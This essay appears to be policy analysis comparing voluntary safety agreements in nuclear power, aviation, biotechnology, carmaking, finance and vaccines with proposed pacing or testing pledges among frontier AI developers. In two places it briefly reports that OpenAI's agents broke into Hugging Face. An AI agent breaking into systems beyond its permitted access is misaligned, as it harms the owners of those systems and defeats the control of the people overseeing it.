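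The United States hasn't had another blackout on the scale of 2003, but such blackouts were already rare, so this is only weak evidence that the mandatory standards work. Cold-weather protection, which the standards didn't cover, provides a better test. After a cold spell cut off power in Texas in 2011, federal investigators recommended that power plants protect their equipment against freezing, but this was voluntary and many plants didn't do enough. In February 2021 a worse freeze left millions of Texans without power, and more than 200 people died. Mandatory federal standards for cold weather followed in 2023.

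Before 2003 the reliability council knew what utilities should do but couldn't make them do it. After the 2011 freeze it could have proposed a mandatory standard for cold weather, but it relied on voluntary guidance for years. The electricity industry also asked for regulation in good faith, which is some evidence against the assumption that AI companies must have a hidden motive when they do the same. But Congress acted on the industry's request only after a major disaster.

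### Airlines

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team is the most encouraging example of voluntary cooperation. The FAA, airlines, aircraft makers and unions formed it in the late 1990s, after crashes of ValuJet and TWA planes killed 340 people in 1996. Its members study accidents and flight data, work out which changes would prevent the most deaths, and agree to carry them out, mostly without new regulations. The FAA says the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008.

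Nobody can be sure how much of that improvement the team caused. Airlines were already replacing old planes with safer ones. The FAA also required many aircraft to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, so part of the gain came from ordinary regulation. The team also started after an unusually bad year, so the figures would probably have improved somewhat without it.

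Fatal crashes are also too rare to measure progress precisely. A country that averaged two a year would still have a 13.5 percent chance (e^−2) of having none in a given year. The team therefore relies on near misses and other flight data, which are more common.

Cooperation is easier in aviation than in most industries because passengers frightened by one airline's crash may avoid all airlines, and airlines don't usually advertise that they crash less than their rivals. The regulator also takes part in the team's work and can make a recommendation compulsory if airlines ignore it. The team is therefore good evidence that companies will share safety data and act on it under a strong regulator, but much weaker evidence of what they would do without one.

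### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have also stopped their own research. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared this could create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers better.

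As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the moratorium, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the experiments resume, with stricter safety precautions for riskier ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into rules in June 1976.

The moratorium is an exception to the hypothesis, since no authority could have punished a scientist for breaking it. But few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another. The pause was short and ended with a conference. A scientist who broke it couldn't have published the results without revealing the violation, so the experiments were nearly worthless to anyone who wanted credit for them. The scientists who called for the moratorium had also asked the NIH to write guidelines, so researchers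 could expect their main funder to take an interest.

The NIH could enforce the rules that followed by withdrawing funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding. Private companies didn't depend on NIH grants, so the rules didn't bind them. Many companies still said they would follow the rules while Congress was considering bills to make them compulsory, as the model of voluntary pollution cuts would predict.

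### Gene-synthesis screening

Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to buy the parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 leading suppliers formed a consortium and agreed to screen orders. They compare each requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, vet the customer, and refuse suspicious orders.

Screening costs money, and a supplier that skips it can sell more cheaply and quickly. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that many major suppliers screen voluntarily but others don't, and that one careless supplier can defeat the system for everyone. A pacing agreement among AI developers could survive a holdout that was years behind, but screening is more vulnerable to holdouts because a small supplier can make the same dangerous sequence as a large one.

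Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. If exactly 80 percent did, a buyer who tried three suppliers at random would have about a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8^3) of reaching at least one that didn't. The goal therefore also depends on suppliers reporting the orders they refuse and on buyers being unable to find out which suppliers are careless. Monrad and colleagues include the second condition among their goals.

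DNA suppliers have asked for a screening law, and in June 2026 AI leaders Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed an open letter calling for mandatory DNA screening. The Trump administration had already promised to replace Biden's screening rules with something easier to enforce. While suppliers waited, the screening standard was due to change on October 13 to require them to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even those that don't resemble anything on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this, but on October 2 Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that it hadn't appeared.

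The White House issued its new national policy on DNA screening 15 months late, on November 5. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. The suppliers must use screening tools that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized.

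A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover companies and individuals who use private money, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would require all suppliers to screen. Neither this bill nor a similar House bill has passed.

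Even a national law would not cover foreign suppliers, and according to ChinaTalk, about a third of the world's suppliers are in China. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could still spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers.

This case matters for AI because a deregulating government wrote the policy. Hopkins attributes the momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, support from the industry and a series of biosecurity incidents. AI developers can point to all three as well. But screening barely slows anyone's research, while a pacing agreement is meant to slow development. The government also chose a rule it could impose through its own spending, and that spending has much less influence on an AI company with billions of dollars in private revenue.

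### Comparing the cases

| | Members | Shared reputation | Ease of checking | Legal backing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | 130 to 160 companies | Strong | Emissions public, other practices self-graded | None for the codes | No faster cuts in pollution, probably fewer accidents |
| Nuclear power | Dozens of utilities | Very strong | Long visits to fixed plants | NRC can close a plant | Apparently good |
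| Power grid before 2007 | Many utilities | Weak | Often only after a failure | Almost none | Known standards broken in 2003 |
| Power grid since 2007 | Many utilities | Weak | Audits and investigations | Large fines | No blackout on the same scale |
| Airlines | Dozens of airlines, with manufacturers and unions | Strong | Public accidents and shared flight data | FAA can impose rules | Far fewer deaths, cause uncertain |
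| DNA moratorium | Few laboratories | Strong | Hard in the laboratory, easy after publication | None, then funding rules | Apparently kept for seven months |
| Gene synthesis | Suppliers in many countries | Moderate | Test orders | Funding rules from 2027 | Incomplete |
| Frontier AI | A handful of developers | Growing | Easy for releases, hard for training | EU powers and some state laws | Too early to tell |

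The table mostly supports the hypothesis, but it covers only six industries or fields besides AI, and they differ in many ways at once. Nuclear power had few companies, a shared reputation, good inspections and a strong regulator, so nobody can tell from this case which of these mattered most. A different choice of industries might also give a different result. People write histories of programs that lasted or failed spectacularly, while an uneventful program that worked may leave few records.

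Industries that regulate themselves aren't a random sample either. Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Such industries are also more likely to face new laws. A bad accident can produce both a self-regulatory body and a tougher regulator. The following years will usually look better than the year of the accident, so it is easy to give the regulator or the industry too much credit for the improvement.

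### How AI differs

Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped the nuclear industry. A few developers train the most capable models, and they increasingly share a reputation. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people began to ask what other companies' agents had done. METR's embedded evaluators also do work similar to an INPO inspection, though METR is an outside organization rather than a team of engineers from rival companies. Using an outside organization is probably sensible, since AI developers would hesitate to let competitors watch them work for two weeks.

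The main difference is competition. In the 1980s most nuclear utilities were regional monopolies, and regulators set their prices. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money, but it didn't lose customers to a competitor. An AI developer that pauses can lose customers, researchers and its technical lead, which makes racing the better choice in the two-developer game. Peer pressure worked slowly at Peach Bottom even without that incentive to race, and it would probably work worse among companies that gain when a competitor is cautious.

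Self-regulation by AI developers is also harder to check. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care wasn't reducing pollution only because a federal law made factories report their emissions, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent public record of how fast companies train models or how often their agents misbehave. If the developers adopted a code, outsiders might not be able to tell ten years later whether it had worked. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists two problems that become worse in these conditions: careless companies can join to improve their image, and members can sign the rules without following them.

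Some law backs AI developers' promises, mainly California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act and the FTC's power to act against deception. But no American agency regulates AI the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates nuclear power.

Orders like the export-control directive of June 2026 are a poor substitute for such a regulator. The NRC closed Peach Bottom for conduct that every other operator could identify and avoid, while Anthropic got no detailed explanation for the directive. If careful companies are as likely to receive an order as careless ones, the threat of an order gives them no reason to be careful.

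Unlike nuclear operators, AI developers also don't have to share the cost of a large accident at another company. Each developer pays for its own accidents, if anyone does, so a rival's carelessness costs it nothing until the public or the government reacts. If Congress required developers to share the cost of large accidents, they would have a reason to inspect one another and complain about careless rivals. Developers could also agree by contract to share these costs. But without a law requiring everyone to join, the safest companies would have the most reason to stay out, since they would expect to pay for other companies' accidents.

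## What happened when governments opposed industry restraint or pressed for speed

The nuclear regulator, the FAA and the NIH all wanted the people they oversaw to be careful, whereas AI developers that want to slow down have a government that prefers that they not. Since 2019, carmakers, financial companies and vaccine makers have each promised restraint while officials opposed it or pressed for speed. The carmakers and vaccine makers kept their promises, but the biggest banks and most insurers left the alliances through which they had made theirs.

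### Four carmakers and California

The Obama administration's fuel-efficiency rules would have raised the average for new cars to 55 miles per gallon by 2025. The Trump administration set out to relax them and to end California's power to keep its own stricter limits. On July 25, 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a compromise with California to cut the greenhouse gas emissions of their new cars nationwide by 3.7 percent a year for model years 2022 to 2026.

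The federal rule that followed in March 2020 required annual cuts of only 1.5 percent (Shepardson, 2020, *Defying Trump, California locks in vehicle emission deals with major automakers*). Over five years, that adds up to about 7 percent, compared with about 17 percent for annual cuts of 3.7 percent (1 − 0.963^5). Under the federal rule, the average would be 40 miles per gallon by 2026 (DieselNet, 2020, *California finalizes fuel efficiency agreements with five automakers*).

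In return, California gave the carmakers an extra year and more flexibility, and spared them the stricter rules that might apply if the state won in court (CalMatters, 2020). The deal was a kind of insurance. Suppose the strict rules would cost a company 10, the federal rules 2 and the compromise 6. If p is the chance that California wins, refusing the deal costs 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p on average, so signing is cheaper when p is above one half. A company could sign for purely commercial reasons, but it would have less reason to if it expected the federal government to defeat California.

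On August 21, Trump attacked Ford on Twitter for not wanting to fight California's regulators. The next day, the leaders of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division told their staff to open an investigation into the deal that same day, according to *Testimony of John W. Elias* (2020). Elias, a career lawyer in the division, testified as a whistleblower.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) gave a different account in a letter to Senator Sheldon Whitehouse. It said it had started looking at the deal in early August because the four companies had issued a joint announcement containing the words "we all agree." If the companies had agreed with one another, they might have broken antitrust law, and California's involvement would not by itself have protected them.

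Both accounts could be partly true. According to Elias, the division's head said staff had adapted the opening memo from an earlier analysis, which fits the department's claim that its interest came before the tweets. But the case stayed open for three months after the companies swore in November that each had agreed only with California. During those months, Elias says, the division's leaders had staff examine California's plan to buy state vehicles only from companies that met its standards. California bought fewer than 2,700 vehicles a year, so that examination is hard to explain as ordinary enforcement.

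The department closed the case on February 7, 2020, without taking action, as Shepardson (2020) reports in *U.S. ends antitrust probe of four automakers over California emissions deal*. That August the companies turned the compromise into binding contracts, and Volvo signed one too. The California Air Resources Board's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars* stresses that these were "individual bilateral agreements."

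The deal survived the investigation, but the investigation may have discouraged other carmakers from joining. The four original members sold about 30 percent of the cars in the United States, according to ICLE (2020). Mercedes-Benz was reportedly preparing to join them in August 2019 but never did. General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Toyota and ten smaller carmakers sided with Trump in court that October, as Krisher and Knickmeyer (2019) report in *Automakers side with Trump in legal fight with California*. General Motors changed sides 20 days after the 2020 election, and Toyota and Fiat Chrysler followed within three months. These three companies seem to have cared at least as much about who would govern next as about the merits of the rules.

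The contracts were also little tested after that. In December 2021 the Biden administration adopted stricter national rules for most of the same model years, so nobody learned how long the companies would have accepted the extra cost.

AI developers could copy the form of the carmakers' deal. Anthropic and OpenAI could each sign a contract with California to wait 60 days before using a new model to help build its successor, and neither company could enforce the other's contract. However, California was able to offer the carmakers relief from existing strict rules. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, requires no waiting, so the state can offer AI developers little except a promise not to pass something tougher. If a federal law stopped states from regulating AI development, California could no longer offer that promise either.

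### Four truck makers and one document

In July 2023 California made a similar deal, the Clean Truck Partnership, with four companies that control about 99 percent of the American market for heavy trucks. They promised to follow the state's rules on zero-emission trucks even if a court found that California had no authority to impose them. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions from Congress revoking the federal permission those rules needed. On August 12 the companies gave up the partnership, according to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025).

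The FTC objected to three features of the agreement. All four companies had signed the same document, so one might try to enforce it against another. They had also promised to obey rules that the state might have no power to make, a promise FTC staff called the "Dead Hand Provision." Finally, California's elected officials had no obvious way to change the terms. The companies promised in writing never to enforce the partnership and never to sign another state agreement with these features. The agency closed the case without deciding whether they had broken the law.

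The truck makers probably didn't need much persuading. They had sued California the day before to escape the partnership, because they no longer wanted to sell so many electric trucks.

The carmakers' separate contracts held up better than the truck makers' joint one, but the two cases differed in more than legal form. The truck makers had lost the state rules that gave them a reason to keep their promise, and they faced different officials. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), the head of the FTC wrote that he had long warned that "there is no ESG exemption from the antitrust laws," referring to environmental, social and governance goals. Ferguson still runs the agency, and he gave the AI companies much the same reply in September.

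A joint cap on training compute could face all the objections the FTC raised to the truck deal. To avoid them, developers could sign separate contracts with a state, give up any right to sue one another, and let the contracts lapse if the state lost its authority, but each of these changes would make the cap easier to escape.

### The insurance and banking alliances

Eight large insurers founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in July 2021 with support from the United Nations. Members promised that the emissions linked to the policies they sold would reach net zero by 2050. The alliance had about 30 members at its peak.

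Munich Re left the alliance on March 31, 2023, saying it saw little room to pursue climate goals jointly without a material antitrust risk. Zurich and Hannover Re left in April. Twenty-three Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members on May 15, questioning whether their commitments were legal and demanding documents. AXA, Allianz, Swiss Re and several others left within two weeks, and by the end of the summer fewer than half of the members remained. The alliance closed in April 2024, and a looser forum that sets no targets for its members replaced it.

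The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lasted longer. It began with 43 banks in April 2021 and grew to more than 140. In October 2022, 19 attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks, but all six stayed for two more years. Goldman Sachs left on December 6, 2024, a month after Trump's re-election, and the other five had left by January 7, 2025. The largest Canadian banks and several Japanese ones left next. The remaining members loosened the alliance's rules in April 2025, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer. The alliance shut down in October 2025 with more than a hundred members, which suggests that an agreement can fail when its most important members leave, even if most of the others stay.

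### Texas v. BlackRock

No court ruled that either alliance was illegal. In the nearest case, eleven states led by Texas sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, which invest other people's money, in November 2024. Two more states joined later. The states accuse the three companies of using their shares in coal companies to reduce the supply of coal. They say the coal companies' output fell by 18 to 19 percent between 2019 and 2022, while the average price rose by 21 to 25 percent. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine also affected energy prices in those years, so the states will have to separate these effects from those of the alleged conduct.

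In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas let most of the case go ahead. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the judge found enough circumstantial evidence of an agreement because the three had joined a climate initiative at about the same time and shared a "moral imperative to combat climate change." This reasoning is worrying for AI developers, because a sincere and public fear of AI could also count as evidence that competitors had conspired to slow it down. But the ruling came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume the states' claims were true. The states also listed dozens of actions, such as votes against coal companies' directors, while the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* have much less to point to.

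Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied doing anything illegal and agreed to pay $29.5 million, a small sum for a company of its size. It also agreed that for five years it would not press companies to cut their carbon emissions or take part in any organization that requires its members to make climate commitments. According to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026), it must also supply documents and witnesses for the case against BlackRock and State Street. If the members of an AI safety agreement were sued together, the first to settle might have to leave the agreement and help the plaintiffs against the rest.

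The other two companies, BlackRock and State Street, are still contesting the suit. On November 2, 2026, the judge narrowed it but kept the claims that Iowa and Nebraska brought on behalf of their electricity customers, as Jarvis (2026) reports in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*. Iowa and Nebraska were the only states seeking damages for indirect buyers, according to MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026), so the companies could still owe large damages.

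The Texas attorney general election may change the case before any trial. Democrat Nathan Johnson will take over the office that leads the case, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*. He could withdraw Texas, but the other states could continue without it.

### Legal threat or changed business interest

The threat of legal action probably explains most of the insurers' exit. Munich Re gave it as the reason, and most of the departures came within weeks of the attorneys general's letter. Some members may have used the threat as an excuse to avoid publishing their first targets, which were due by the end of July 2023. But the alliance dropped that requirement in July, and the companies that had left didn't come back. Several also kept their own climate targets, which suggests that they objected more to committing jointly than to having targets.

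Legal demands alone do not easily explain why the banks left, since the banks faced them in 2022 and stayed. The election in late 2024 then made climate rules less likely and membership more awkward for any bank that wanted good relations with Washington. The suit against BlackRock, filed nine days before Goldman left, may also have frightened them. Because the election and the suit came in the same month, nobody can precisely separate their effects.

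Membership also seems to have had little effect on the banks' lending. In a 2024 paper, Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found that banks with net-zero commitments hadn't cut lending to the industries they targeted any more than other banks had. A bank that had gained little from membership and changed little because of it could easily leave once staying became a nuisance.

Governments can also give companies a business reason to abandon restraint. A 2021 Texas law restricts public contracts with financial companies that the state believes are boycotting fossil fuels, and Texas blacklisted BlackRock. BlackRock has since won back the state's Republican leaders while investing in data centers and the gas plants that power them, according to *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026). A company in that position can conclude that its climate promises are bad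 for business without losing a lawsuit. An AI developer with large federal contracts could reach the same conclusion about a pacing agreement.

### The vaccine makers' pledge

In the summer of 2020, Trump repeatedly suggested that a COVID-19 vaccine might be ready around the November 3 election. Many Americans worried that the government would approve one too early. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who said they would get vaccinated fell from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September.

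On September 8, the heads of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GSK, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi signed a public pledge. They promised to apply for approval or emergency authorization only after a vaccine had proved safe and effective in a large, final-stage (Phase 3) trial that met the requirements of expert regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The FDA had already said in June that a vaccine should be at least 50 percent effective. Because a trial can only estimate effectiveness, the agency also wanted the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 30 percent. It later decided that companies should follow at least half the participants for two months after their last dose before asking for emergency authorization. The White House held up this guidance for about two weeks. The FDA then published the requirement on October 6 in a document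 for its outside advisers, and Trump called it a "political hit job."

Pfizer had hoped to have results in October, but the two-month safety rule kept it from applying for authorization until the third week of November. It announced its first results on November 9 and applied on November 20. By then 170 participants had caught COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented about 95 percent of cases (1 − 8/162). The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11. Moderna applied ten days after Pfizer. No company that signed the pledge broke it.

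But the pledge may have had little to do with this, because the FDA's standard alone could have produced the same dates. A company that applied in October without the data would have expected a refusal, and it would have frightened the people it hoped to vaccinate. The pledge might have helped indirectly, by making it harder for the White House to find one company willing to apply early and then press the FDA to approve its vaccine, though there is no good evidence that any of the nine companies wanted to apply early.

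The companies ran little antitrust risk either, because they had promised only to do what the FDA required anyway. A public agreement among nine competitors not to bring their products to market too soon sounds like a restriction on output, but a plaintiff would have struggled to show that this one had kept any doses off the market.

Some foreign developers went faster. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August, before the large trial had started. This put little pressure on the nine companies, because Sputnik V couldn't be sold in the United States without the FDA's permission. Chinese AI models need no such permission, and Americans can download many of them for free.

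### Conditions for a promise that holds

Four conditions favored the vaccine makers. Their pledge cost them little, an independent regulator could reject a bad application, the standard already existed, and each company's commitment ended after a few months, when it had its trial results. The climate alliances asked for commitments until 2050, wrote their own standards and had no regulator to enforce them. The difference in cost is less clear, since the banks' commitments also cost little, at least until officials began to punish membership.

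Developers can use these conditions to judge both the 60-day wait and a narrower pledge. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could promise not to release a model until an outside laboratory has tested whether it helps beginners make biological weapons and has published the result.

| | Vaccine pledge | Climate alliances | 60-day wait | Testing pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to members | Low | Low at first | High | Low if the tests are quick |
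| Regulator that can refuse | FDA | None | None in the United States | None in the United States |
| Existing standard | Phase 3 trials | Members wrote their own | None | Some tests, but no agreed pass mark |
| Duration | Months | Until 2050 | As long as models keep improving | Could end on a fixed date |

The 60-day wait does badly on all four. It is closer to the climate alliances than to the vaccine pledge, but it looks more like a traditional cartel than the alliances did, because the developers would be limiting their own products, while the banks and insurers mostly tried to influence other companies' emissions. But three developers can watch one another more easily than 140 banks can, and they may fear a catastrophe more than banks fear climate change.

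The testing pledge has better prospects. If the laboratory could finish in two weeks while the company prepared its launch, the pledge would cause almost no delay. It would also fit the White House Accord, whose signers have already accepted outside auditors, so the administration would have less reason to attack it. The companies could let it expire after two years, or as soon as Congress passed a testing law.

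An AI pledge has no equivalent of the FDA, so a developer that got a terrible test result could publish it and release the model the same afternoon. The companies could add a pass mark, at some antitrust risk, but they would have to choose it themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could publish one without any new law, which would give the companies a standard they hadn't written. It couldn't refuse a release, though, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, so the White House could pressure it more easily than it pressured the FDA. In Europe, a pledge based on the EU's Code of Practice might carry some authority because the European Commission has the power to withdraw a model.

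A pledge about release also works better for vaccines than for AI. An untested vaccine in a company's freezer hurts nobody, but an AI model can do damage before it is released, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.
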